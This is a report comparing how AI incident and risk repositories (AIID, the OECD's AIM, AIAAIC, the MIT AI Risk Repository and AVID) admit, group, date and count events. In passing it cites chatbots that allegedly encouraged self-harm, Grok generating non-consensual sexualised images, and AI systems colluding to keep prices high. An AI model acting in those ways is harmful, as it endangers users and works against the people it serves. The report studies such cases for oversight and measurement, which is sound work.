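The table applies each repository's rule to the same five events. "Stated" means the repository's text gives the verdict for that kind of case. "Inferred" means the verdict follows from applying its general rule.

| Event | AIID | AIM, under the OECD's definitions | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank clerk stops a transfer prompted by a cloned voice | Incident, as near harm (stated) | Hazard (inferred) | Probably admitted (inferred) |
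| A lawyer catches invented citations in a private draft | Issue or product error (stated) | Hazard at most (inferred) | Probably not admitted, unless it becomes a controversy (inferred) |
| A chatbot goes down for a few hours | Outside scope, unless it has documented serious effects (stated) | Neither, unless it leads to a listed harm (inferred) | Admitted if there is a backlash (inferred) |
| AI training data leaks through ordinary access controls | Outside scope (stated) | Arguably an incident (inferred) | Probably admitted (inferred) |
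| Researchers demonstrate a vulnerability in a laboratory | Issue (stated) | Hazard (inferred) | Possibly admitted for its potential impact (inferred) |

AIID's guide covers all five cases, so its users have to guess the least. The OECD's methodology page gives definitions but no worked examples of this kind. AIAAIC's reviewers also apply criteria from a user guide, and these could change some of the verdicts in the last column.

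The repositories differ most clearly on the training-data leak. AIID leaves it out because AI was the purpose of the project and did not cause the exposure. The OECD's definition of an incident covers the "development" of an AI system and harm that it causes "indirectly". Under that definition, a company that gathers private messages to develop a model and then lets them leak may have violated privacy rights. AIID's rule suits engineers studying how AI systems fail, who would learn little from the case, but a privacy regulator might well want to count it as a harm of building AI.

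Similar rules can lead to different statistics, as the laboratory vulnerability shows. AIID could reasonably label it an "issue" and the OECD a "hazard", but AIID counts issues separately from incidents, while the OECD's AIM lists hazards with incidents and includes them in its headline total. In AVID, a weakness like this would be an ordinary entry.

Repositories rarely apply their admission rules to a case like the private draft, because someone in the law firm would first have to tell the press or submit a report, and few firms have any reason to do so.

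### Where AIM's models go wrong

AIM's published labels do not always follow the OECD's definitions. On 5 December 2026 it listed a case very like the bank clerk's. A scammer had used AI-generated images to persuade an 81-year-old man in Taiwan to send money for supposed funeral expenses, but bank staff and police stopped him before he sent any. The case should therefore be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but the model labelled it an incident, even though its explanation described the harm as "narrowly averted". The explanation relies on the attempted fraud, though one could argue that deceiving the man was itself a harm.

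AIM's models have also been inconsistent about outages. In July 2026, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex went down worldwide. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) states that the outage did not cause harm as the framework defines it, yet AIM listed the event. When several chatbots failed at once in September, the model's explanation in OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) described the disruption as "a direct harm to users' ability to access and use the AI services". Loss of access to a chatbot is not on the OECD's list of harms, though an outage could lead to a listed harm if a hospital or power grid depended on the service.

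A third kind of error concerns what counts as an AI system. In five of the 37 entries from the two dates, the supposed system was computer chips or the data centres that would hold them. A chip does not infer anything by itself, so it falls outside the OECD's definition of an AI system. In one entry, creditors of SpaceX objected to sending chips into orbit because they could not repossess the chips after a default. The model labelled this a hazard. In another, US officials allegedly obstructed investigations into chip smuggling, which the model labelled an incident.

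Thirty-seven entries are too few to estimate AIM's overall error rate, and the methodology page does not give one. Even a small rate would matter, because the models reject about 97% of the events they examine. If they wrongly admitted 1% of unrelated events, they would add almost ten false entries a day, about a third of AIM's output.

Readers can see these mistakes because AIM publishes an explanation with each entry, but if GPT-4o mini discards a real incident at the second step, no public entry shows that AIM considered it. The OECD could estimate how often this happens by having people check a random sample of rejected events, but the sample would need to be large. If reviewers checked 300 and found no missed incidents, as many as 1% of rejected events, or about ten a day, could still be real incidents. They would need to check about 3,000 and find none to be reasonably confident that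 AIM was missing no more than one a day.

That audit would still miss events that never received an AI tag. An early article about the Dutch tax authority wrongly accusing families of fraud might have described an overzealous agency without mentioning its algorithm. Event Registry would not tag such a story as AI, so the language models would never receive it. Incidents involving algorithms in welfare, hiring and lending are more likely to be missed this way than those involving chatbots or driverless cars, because reporters are less likely to know that an algorithm was involved. AIM also relies on news alone for now, though the OECD plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions.

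### Where AIID's editors go wrong

AIID's main weakness is its limited capacity. Atherton recorded 109 new incident numbers from February to April 2026, or about 1.2 a day. At its recent rate, AIM adds 109 entries in four days. Hazards and duplicates account for part of the difference, but two editors could not examine 1,000 news events a day, however they defined an incident.

Because the editors can't cover everything, the database also reflects what they had time to look for. The records added from May to July included a cluster of cases from Kosovo, along with many autonomous-vehicle incidents and older chatbot harms. The roundup for that quarter (AI Incident Database, 2026) attributes such clusters to editors working through older reporting and following up earlier research, and warns readers not to treat them as a measure of how often harm occurs. An analyst who downloaded the data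 without reading the roundup could mistake the Kosovo cases for a surge in incidents there.

The guide also leaves much to the editors' judgement. They must decide when an effect goes beyond "ordinary inconvenience" and when a chain of events is "credible". The guide's rules are defaults, and editors may depart from them if a strict reading would make a record less accurate, less clear or less fair to the evidence. This lets editors handle unusual cases sensibly, but they may disagree about how to do so. Since ordinary cases need only one editor's approval, such disagreements may never be noticed.

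Atherton and McGregor list five biases for editors to watch for, with a remedy for each. Editors may believe a weak allegation because it fits what they already think of the company, in which case they should ask what evidence would change their verdict. They may favour English-language and heavily publicised cases, so they should search local outlets, regulators' notices and sources in other languages when they can. They may also trust machine-generated summaries too much, apply one country's assumptions about harm to another, or judge an event with hindsight.

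AIM has better geographical coverage than AIID. Its 20 newest entries on 5 December included cases from Brazil, Hungary, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam. Two of these, on AI-assisted phishing in Hungary and AI-assisted fraud in Brazil, described national trends, but AIM's models labelled both as incidents. AIID's editors would probably have rejected them at the first question, unless the articles also identified particular attacks.

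### When the evidence is uncertain

Paeth and colleagues, who include both of AIID's current editors, reviewed the more than 750 incidents then in the database to find out where their methods worked poorly. They distinguish unavailable facts from unattainable ones. If a company knows which version of a model it was running but declines to publish it, the fact is unavailable to editors, and mandatory reporting could help. If nobody kept the relevant logs, or somebody destroyed them, the fact is unattainable because even the company can't recover it, and mandatory reporting could not help.

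Uncertainty affects four parts of a record:

- **Cause.** Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system.
- **System details.** News reports often omit technical information, and the developer may not have it either if customers have adapted the model or connected it to other software.
- **Extent of harm.** The number of people harmed or exposed may be unknown.
- **Severity.** Intangible harms, such as a violation of rights, are hard to observe. Annotators may not be able to tell whether such a harm occurred or merely could have.

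Paeth and colleagues describe remedies from two of the taxonomies that AIID hosts. In Goals, Methods, and Failures, which covers the technical causes of incidents, annotators mark each finding as "known" or "potential", save the passage they relied on, and record their reasoning. For example, if a lawyer files invented citations without naming the tool, an annotator could record a language model's error as a potential cause. Someone else could change it to known if the lawyer later confirmed it.

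The harm taxonomy from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, deals with uncertain harm by separating tangible from intangible harm. Annotators may record a tangible harm only if there is observable injury, loss or damage. Adding detailed questions about the circumstances of each case reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it.

These remedies covered only part of the database. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy to 188 incidents and the CSET taxonomy to 214, each roughly a quarter of the total. Paeth and colleagues acknowledged that AIID's core editing method did not explicitly address this kind of uncertainty.

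Version 2 of the guide partly fills the gap. It tells editors to say who made any disputed claim that a video is a deepfake, and not to present a detection tool's output as proof. It also includes a sample note for cases where a source alleges that AI was involved but nobody has identified the system.

Such notes are optional free text, however, so researchers cannot easily filter by them. The word "allegedly" in a title is also of little help, because it may cast doubt on the event itself, the use of AI, or only the harm. A researcher who wants only cases with confirmed AI involvement must read the attached reports one by one. AIID could fix this with one required field showing whether the evidence of AI involvement came from the company's own admission, an official finding, press reporting or a disputed claim.

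## Deciding where one incident ends and the next begins

An event that passes the admission tests can become one record or many. AIID has a single record for the Dutch tax authority's false accusations of fraud against families. Paeth and colleagues point out that editors could instead have treated the harm to each family as a separate incident. The scandal would then make up a much larger share of the database, even though the facts would be the same.

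AIID's records on Tesla cars mix the two approaches. One record covers a single pile-up in a tunnel and another covers a US regulator's investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents, but each counts as one incident. Editors can't always split grouped crashes into separate records, because reports often don't give enough detail to tell them apart.

### AIID's rules

When a new source describes an event that AIID already covers, editors attach the source to the existing record, even if it adds victims, corrects figures or reports a lawsuit, recall or apology. In an example from Atherton and McGregor, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, a regulator later investigates, and editors add the regulator's notice to the original record.

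A separate event is a variant of a known incident if it involves the same AI system and substantially similar causes and harms. According to the AI Incident Database's public page for *Incident 975*, editors group variants under the first reported incident instead of listing them separately. A variant therefore doesn't add to the number of incidents.

McGregor and colleagues introduced variants in 2022 to save editors' time. In their hypothetical example, a facial recognition system at a checkpoint misidentifies one person after another, and each error after the first becomes a variant. Under their numbering scheme, AIID:100.3 would be a variant of Incident 100.

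If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the events, or if the causes differ substantially, editors usually create a new incident and link the two as "related". Related incidents may share an actor, a campaign, a lawsuit or a response, but the link doesn't mean they had the same cause. AIID's pages also automatically list incidents with similar text, but this list is a poor guide to how incidents are connected. For Incident 975, about chatbots that promote self-harm, it includes a 2017 loop involving a Wikipedia anti-vandalism bot.

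Editors may also create a new incident for an event that qualifies as a variant, if grouping it with the original incident would obscure differences in actors, locations, institutional responses or historical significance. This exception is broad, because a repeat of the same failure usually happens to someone else or somewhere else. Editors could reasonably record ten similar failures as one incident with nine variants or as ten separate incidents.

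A coordinated campaign can be one incident if the source presents it as a single operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Atherton and McGregor usually prefer separate incidents when sources independently document different victims, dates, countries or methods and separate records would make the incidents easier to find. Editors can also record both a campaign and one event within it, using the same report for both. For example, AIID has records for broad Russian disinformation campaigns and another for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Editors are not allowed to create a record for every post, image or target just to increase the number of entries.

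### Choosing the date

AIID gives each incident one date. Editors use the first of these that they can establish:

1. the date of the harmful event
2. the date harm first occurred in an ongoing episode
3. the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. the date of the first public report of harm
6. the publication date of the main source

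AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after allegedly discussing it with ChatGPT. The editor's note, also on the Japanese version of the page, AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1192* (2025), gives the incident date as 11 April 2025, the day he reportedly died. His parents sued on 26 August. The note also mentions conversations about suicidal thoughts from January and suicide attempts in March, so an editor who saw the case as an ongoing episode could have chosen an earlier date.

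Other records don't describe a comparable event that can be dated. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* covers OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of a mental health crisis or emotional dependence on the chatbot. It is dated 27 October 2025, when OpenAI released the estimate. A chart of incidents by month would therefore count a death in the month it happened, but a much larger, continuing problem in the month a company announced it.

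### How AIM groups articles

Event Registry, the news platform that supplies AIM, first groups articles into events. AIM's software then converts the summary of each new event into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and finds the ten existing entries whose summary embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For lists *a* and *b*, it is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths:

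cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0. Real embeddings typically contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Two summaries can score high because they cover similar subjects, even if they describe different events. Summaries of two teenagers' deaths after conversations with chatbots may be nearly identical, while summaries of one death and the campaign for a new law that follows it may be quite different. OpenAI's o3-mini therefore makes the final decision about whether the new event belongs with any of the ten candidates. When many events concern the same subject, the right match might not be among those ten.

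AIM continues to add articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The comparison with existing entries could still catch some of these errors, but it often doesn't.

AIID treats Raine's death as a single incident, but AIM has at least three entries for it. OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) dates from August, when the family sued. OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), whose summary doesn't name him, dates from November, when OpenAI denied responsibility. OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) covers his mother's campaign for legislation the following April. An annual count of AIM entries would include two incidents in 2025 and one in 2026 for the same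 death.

AIM can also combine events that should be separate. OECD's *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025) covers the deaths of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old in one entry. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) covers seven lawsuits involving four suicides. Five days later, OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covered the same seven lawsuits again.

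The four-day window only partly explains why AIM splits one episode into several entries. In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualised images of people without their consent. AIID has one incident for the episode, with 28 reports, according to AI Incident Database's *Report 6787* (2026). AIM has at least seven entries, one each dated 2, 3, 7, 8 and 21 January and two dated 23 January. The window alone would have produced about three, starting on 2, 7 and 21 January. The two from 23 January, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026), both give a figure of 3 million images, about 23,000 of them depicting children.

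### One deepfake campaign, counted both ways

Suppose a group makes 40 deepfake videos in which six named people appear to recommend a fraudulent investment. The videos circulate in three countries over several weeks, and one of the six sues a year later.

| How the campaign becomes records | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| One record for the campaign | 1 | 2 with the lawsuit, or 1 if software merges it |
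| One record per country | 3 | 4 with the lawsuit |
| One record per named victim | 6 | 7 with the lawsuit |
| The campaign plus one record per victim | 7 | No such rule |
| Each victim's story, plus one later follow-up for each | 6, as follow-ups join existing records | 13 with the lawsuit |

AIID's rules allow one to seven incidents here, depending on how well sources document each victim and whether separate records would be useful. Editors could also record the first victim's case as an incident and the other five as variants, which would keep the count at one. They should not create 40 records just because there were 40 videos.

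AIM's count could range from one to 13 or more, depending on when news outlets publish and whether the software links the stories, so each new burst of coverage could add an entry. The lawsuit would probably also create an incident in the following year, even if the group had stopped making videos. In AIID, the lawsuit would not change the number or dates of incidents.

### Twelve records and a count of 110,025

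Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users seeking support. For each matching record, the model estimated a minimum and maximum number of harms, and the software added up the estimates. By default, the model read only the record's title, description and list of parties, not the attached articles.

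| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Records that fully matched | 2 | 12 |
| Assessed number of harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Records about individuals | 2 | 6 |

The number of matching records rose sixfold and the number about individuals rose threefold, but the assessed number of harms rose by a factor of 5,000 to 55,000. The software is supposed to report no trend when either year has fewer than three full matches, so it should not have reported one here. Mengesha and colleagues used the figures as lower bounds alongside separate estimates of the true number of conversations.

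Besides the six individual cases, the 2025 matches included three safety tests and three composite stories. One composite was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk with AI characters. The other two make up almost all of the total, and their descriptions match Incident 975 and Incident 1253.

Mengesha and colleagues don't give a figure for each record, but the totals suggest a breakdown. Incident 975, whose title refers to "at least 10,000" chatbots, probably accounts for 10,000 of the minimum, leaving 14 for the other 11 records. The maximum is 10,000 plus 100,000 plus 25, so Incident 1253 probably accounts for the 100,000.

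Neither large number answers the query. Incident 975 is based on one article, from the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, about research by the company Graphika. In that article, the 10,000 are chatbots advertised as "sexualized, minor-presenting personas", not chatbots that encourage self-harm. AIID's title combines the two subjects, and a model given only the title and description could not have detected the difference. Almost all of the minimum therefore comes from a count of chatbots associated with a different harm.

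OpenAI's estimate covers users worldwide who showed signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. It doesn't show how many were in the United States or how often ChatGPT responded badly. It is also weekly, so 100,000 is not a sensible maximum for a year.

AIID lists these records alongside individual deaths because it accepts harm to groups as well as to identifiable people. Paeth and colleagues explain that AIID chooses to index harm to society even though such incidents are the hardest to compare with others. As a result, AIID's page for one group of harmed people, *chatgpt users experiencing suicidal ideation*, lists Raine's death and OpenAI's estimate one after the other, as one incident each.

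The safety tests matched because the query counted harmful responses rather than injuries. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice to a tester could match as fully as one that gave it to a person who later died. Under Version 2 of AIID's guide, which came out after the search, an editor might leave such tests out and classify Incident 975 as an issue.

AIM gave a different result for much the same question. Mengesha and colleagues found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates by hand, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The assessed counts were one for 2024 and four for 2025.

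Other subjects have the same problem. A search of AIID for deepfake investment scams found 13 matches in 2024 and 21 in 2025, an increase of about 60%, while the maximum number of harms rose about 880-fold, from 1,101 to 970,166.

### What to check before counting

A user should first decide whether to count events, victims, conversations or bursts of news coverage. Someone counting deaths should remove safety tests and product surveys, while a count of dangerous chatbot responses might include the tests but would require finding out how many responses each one recorded.

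To remove duplicates from AIM, a user has to search for the names of people, products and court cases, because entries on the same event can be months apart. AIM's website limits each download to 100 results, so the user may need to combine several files first. In AIID, a user should look for campaigns that have both an overall record and records for particular events. Both kinds of record may be legitimate, but adding up their victims would count some people twice.

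The date field also needs checking, especially for cases near the end of a year. A lawsuit filed in January may concern a death the previous spring. AIID's editors don't always explain an unusual choice of date, so users may have to look in the attached reports.

The standard fields in AIID's guide include the people or groups harmed but not their number. A user who needs that number has to find it in the sources and check that it refers to the right harm, place and period. The safest approach is to report the number of records and the number of people separately, and to recalculate the total number of people without the largest record. For the self-harm query, leaving out Incidents 975 and 1253 would probably have reduced the maximum for 2025 from 110,025 to 25.

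## Choosing documents and vulnerabilities: the MIT AI Risk Repository and AVID

The curators of the MIT AI Risk Repository and AVID collect documents and vulnerabilities rather than harmful events, so they rarely have to settle when something happened or how many people it hurt. Both collections have grown a lot, partly because the curators have changed what they accept and how they record it.

### How documents enter the MIT repository

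Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, looked for documents that propose a framework or other structured list of AI risks and cover several industries and places. They excluded documents about a single product or a single type of risk, along with theses, book chapters, commentaries and anything not in English. After registering their research plan in April 2024, they added the exclusion for single types of risk and another for documents about sources of risk or methods of assessing it.

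On 4 April 2024, the MIT AI Risk Repository team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. A record had to contain a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search would have missed records that referred only to "ethical issues" or "social impacts".

Searches and expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two authors screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, software that learns from each decision and moves records likely to be relevant up the queue. They checked 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread. One of their stopping rules was a run of 50 irrelevant records. That rule is weak by itself. The team found only 91 documents worth reading in full, so even in a randomly ordered queue, 50 consecutive records would contain nothing relevant about three times in four.

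The software also placed a paper that the team already knew to be relevant several thousand records down the queue. The team blamed a bug, switched to a different model and found the paper within two records.

The team read the 91 documents and included 43. The database search, which covered thousands of records, found 21 of them, slightly less than half. Another 13 came from citations in other documents, and experts suggested the remaining nine.

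Since then, the team has found new documents through suggestions. It emails authors whose documents it has admitted, asks experts at meetings and runs a public form. From May 2024 to March 2025 it received 44 suggestions and admitted 22. At least one reviewer screens each suggestion, according to the AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). The team publishes a list of what it includes and excludes, so outsiders can check its decisions. But a framework that nobody suggests can stay out even if the original search would have found it.

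The team also seems to have relaxed its rule against narrow documents. In the first version, every document with risks the team could classify covered at least two subdomains, the narrower of the repository's two levels of subject category. Later additions include a framework on harm to nonhuman animals and a report on interactions between AI systems, each of which covers only one subdomain. These documents fill gaps but make the collection less representative of general frameworks.

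### How MIT built its two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues found that existing frameworks classified risks in two incompatible ways. Some described how a risk arises, such as humans creating dangerous AI by mistake, while others listed specific hazards and harms, such as poor training data or misuse. The team therefore built a causal taxonomy and a domain taxonomy, and classified each risk under both where possible.

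The MIT AI Risk Repository uses categories developed through best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers take an existing scheme, try to classify their material with it, and change it wherever the material does not fit. This is faster than starting from nothing, but the result still reflects the assumptions of the original scheme.

The causal taxonomy began as a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which combined two stages (before and after deployment) with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, the environment, or the AI system itself) to give eight paths to dangerous AI. Coders found "cause" too broad because it seemed to include intent and timing, so they replaced it with "actor". An expert then objected that "actor" blurred the difference between an AI agent and a tool, since a gun used to kill someone is not an actor. The team settled on "entity". The final version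 classifies risks by entity (human or AI), intent (whether the outcome was expected or unexpected for whoever was pursuing a goal) and timing (before or after deployment).

Coders can also answer each question with "other", which they use when a risk fits two answers or when the source is unclear. An early draft had separate codes for "both" and "unclear". Merging them made coding simpler, but users can no longer tell a risk that arises at both stages from one whose author never mentioned timing. In the April 2025 edition of the paper, "other" accounts for 20% of answers on entity, 25% on timing and 31% on intent.

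The domain taxonomy began as a 2022 list of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. One MIT author tried it on 100 risks and found no suitable place for technical failures or for attacks on AI systems. The team added a domain for AI safety and failures and several subdomains. The same author then coded another 100 risks, followed by the remaining 577. Autonomous weapons briefly had their own subdomain before the team grouped them with cyberattacks and mass harm.

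The finished taxonomy has seven domains:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains overlap, but coders assign each risk to only one. AI-written disinformation, for example, could belong under misinformation or malicious use. The AI Incident Database hosts this taxonomy as well as the causal one.

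### From a sentence to a coded row

Five authors extracted the risks, usually with one author per document. For each document, they recorded the title, authors and year, the names and descriptions of the risk categories, and the page numbers. One reviewer then coded each risk and discussed it with the team if necessary.

One risk, from a 2024 preprint by Cui and colleagues about large language models, concerns the toolchain, the software that developers use to build a model. Slattery and colleagues give the risk's entity code and explain why they chose it. The other codes below follow from their definitions.

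| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Cui and colleagues, 2024 | Copied from the document |
| Risk | The toolchain "could bring threats to the developed LLM" | Copied from the document |
| Entity | Other | Humans or AI could exploit the toolchain |
| Intent | Probably other | The sentence mentions neither a goal nor a mistake |
| Timing | Probably pre-deployment | Developers use the toolchain to build the model |
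| Subdomain | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | The definition names software development toolchains |

Another coder could reasonably disagree with the codes for timing and intent. They might choose "other" for timing, because an attacker could exploit a toolchain flaw after deployment. They might choose "unintentional" for intent, because Slattery and colleagues' longer description of the subdomain includes toolchain vulnerabilities that arise "unintentionally". Slattery and colleagues measured agreement on which documents to admit, and two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 test records. They have no such figure for the categories because only one person coded each risk.

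Coders are supposed to follow the source's wording rather than guess what its author meant. This limits their influence, but the code they assign can then depend on grammar. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may hold developers responsible for bias but write phrases such as "the model generates", in which case the coder records AI as the entity. In the April 2025 edition, AI is the entity for 70% of the risks under unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. That figure describes how authors write about discrimination, so it is not evidence of who is to blame.

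### What a row count measures

If ten documents list leaks of personal data by chatbots as a risk, the database has at least ten rows for that risk. It may have more, because the team extracts both categories and subcategories, so a framework with a privacy category and a subcategory for leaks can produce a row for each.

Some of the documents also share authors. Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomies from 2021, 2022 and 2023 are all in the repository, and the first two cover the same 13 subdomains. The repository also includes the taxonomy that Abercrombie and colleagues built for AIAAIC, so its data include another repository's categories.

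The number of rows also depends on how finely the team divides a document. One framework added in December 2024 has more than 300 risk categories, but that whole update, which covered 13 documents, added only about 300 rows. The team must have left out or combined many of the framework's categories. Giving each category its own row could have doubled the size of the update.

The headline total of 1,612 rows in April 2025 includes 87 that the team discarded because they did not fit its definition of a risk. Another 135 gave too little information, and the remaining 1,390 had causal codes.

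A subject's share of rows therefore measures how often authors list it and in how much detail. It does not measure how likely or serious the risk is, which the database doesn't record. The share of documents that mention a subject is a better guide to how widespread a concern is among authors, because each document counts only once, however many risks it lists. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between August 2024 and April 2025, misinformation fell from 7% of risks to 4%, while the share of documents mentioning it rose from 44% to 46%.

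Repetition does no harm if the repository serves as a checklist, because a company checking whether it has considered data leaks needs only one of the ten rows. This was the repository's first purpose. In a launch announcement from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), Thompson described it as a "comprehensive checklist" for finding gaps in how organisations respond to AI risk.

Slattery and colleagues mistakenly say that AIID has over 3,000 real-world cases of harm or near harm. It had fewer than half that many incidents even in spring 2026, so they probably used the number of reports.

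### Four versions of the MIT repository

| Version | Documents | Risks | Subdomains | Change to the categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 | First release |
| 2, December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 | 23 | None announced |
| 3, April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 | Multi-agent risks added |
| 4, December 2025 | 74 | Over 1,700 | 24 | None announced |

The December 2024 update added rows under the existing categories. The team planned quarterly updates for 2025, including any changes to definitions, and called adding or removing categories a "stretch goal". It published two versions that year, and the first added a category.

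Version 3 added about 600 rows from nine documents, according to the team's own history. About a seventh of the documents therefore supplied more than a third of the rows at the time. The new documents supplied more than 60 rows each on average, compared with 18 per document in the first version.

These additions lowered the share of risks with AI as the entity from 51% in August 2024 to 41% in April 2025, although the definition of entity had not changed. If the older codes also stayed the same, AI was the entity for only about 30% of the risks added in between. The drop reflects the content of the new documents and does not show that researchers had changed their minds about who causes AI risks.

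The new subdomain covers risks from AI systems that interact with one another. The team drew on a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) introduces as a case for extending safety research beyond single systems. It describes three ways for such interactions to go wrong:

- **Miscoordination:** systems with the same goal fail to work together. In one example, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, even though all of them were trying to clear it.
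- **Conflict:** systems with different goals compete harmfully, for instance over shared resources.
- **Collusion:** systems cooperate in ways that people do not want, such as keeping prices high.

By April 2025, multi-agent risks made up 3% of coded risks, all from three documents added in the same update. Either no earlier document described such a risk, or nobody moved the older rows into the new subdomain. A chart of the repository would show multi-agent risks rising from zero to 3%, but much of that rise could come from the new label.

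A few detailed documents can distort the row count. The multi-agent risks subdomain has about three times as many rows as competitive dynamics, which covers races between AI developers or states, even though only 5% of documents discuss multi-agent risks and 21% discuss competitive dynamics.

Adding the subdomain introduced errors into the paper's totals. The coverage table marks Hammond and colleagues' report under multi-agent risks but lists its total as zero subdomains. The totals for the other two documents with that mark are also one too low. Whoever updated the table seems to have added the new column but left it out of the sums.

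In August 2024, Slattery and colleagues found that the average document in the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains, and the broadest covered 16 (70%). In the April 2025 edition, the median document covers eight of 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20.

Low coverage also results partly from the method. The team built its subdomains by pooling risks from all the documents, so a specialised document was bound to miss many subdomains. For example, a report on catastrophic risks may leave out unequal performance across groups because that is outside its subject.

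The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announces nine more documents and about 200 new risk categories. Two of the documents classify real incidents, so the repository now includes some risks that researchers derived from incident reports. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 risks from 74 documents, only 113 more risks than in April 2025. The team may have removed or merged some rows, or 200 may have been a loose estimate.

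The 2026 material includes no new version of the repository. The March 2026 publication has the same 74 documents as version 4, and a guide that the MIT AI Risk Initiative wrote for AI assistants lists December 2025 as the latest update. In it, the initiative tells assistants to check the live pages before quoting a total, but this may not give them the current figure, because its About Us page still has the April 2025 totals. A separate tool, the AI Risk Navigator, reached version 1.0.0 in 2026. The initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes it as a way to view risks, incidents and governance documents side by side, so its version number does not show whether the repository's contents have changed.

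In the April 2025 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 4.3 is fraud and scams. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page has them the other way round. An analyst who combined data from both sources by number would file scams under weapons, so matching categories by name is safer.

### What AVID accepts

AVID has two kinds of entry, reports and vulnerabilities. A report describes a particular finding, while a vulnerability entry describes a weakness and may have several reports attached. Unlike a report in AIID, an AVID report is itself an entry.

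Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's website. All 40 vulnerabilities had identifiers from 2022 or 2023. The paper describes AVID's reports as "concrete incidents", but the example it reproduces names no one who suffered harm and would not be an incident under AIID's rules. The example concerns a small language model that labels text as positive or negative. The model gave biased results for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]", depending on the country.

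AVID's identifiers are also a poor guide to dates. That report is numbered AVID-2025-R0002, but its finding comes from a March 2022 tweet, so a chart based on the identifiers would place it three years late.

AVID's maintainers relaunched the database in 2026 with a narrower scope. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* explains that the database used to cover all AI and machine-learning systems but will now cover general-purpose AI, including generative models, assistants such as ChatGPT, developer tools, and applications and agents built on such models. The maintainers kept the older records and added a note that entries from before 2025 had a broader scope. The biased text classifier would probably be outside the new scope, but it has a 2025 number, so a user who removed everything from before 2025 would still keep it.

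The relaunch added 277 reports, raising AVID's visible total from 10 to nearly 290. Most of the increase came from existing findings that AVID's maintainers imported. Some reports describe flaws that already had CVE identifiers, including flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent. Others came from automated tools that test language models for weaknesses, and a few from companies such as Wiz and Mindgard. Adding AVID's total to a count of CVE entries would therefore count some flaws twice.

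Anyone can submit a report, and the maintainers control what they publish. Majumdar does not name the reviewers or set out a test that a submission must pass. Much of the announcement is about making submissions easier. Given a web address, an AI agent can now turn the page into a report ready to submit. Majumdar says almost all early submitters found the long form a burden. The agent removes that burden, but it may misread a page, and someone using it to save time may not check every field.

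AVID's maintainers have stopped adding vulnerability records for now because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. This avoids imposing a disputed definition, but it also removes the main way of grouping new reports about the same weakness. If a tester tries the same attack on ten models and submits ten reports, AVID could have ten entries with no new vulnerability record to connect them.

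### AVID's move to a library of taxonomies

AVID originally mapped every record to its own taxonomy, called SEP after its three domains of security, ethics and performance. Auditors could use these domains to see what kind of failure a record described. Developers had a separate lifecycle view, whose six stages, from understanding the business problem to deployment, came from a standard method for data-mining projects.

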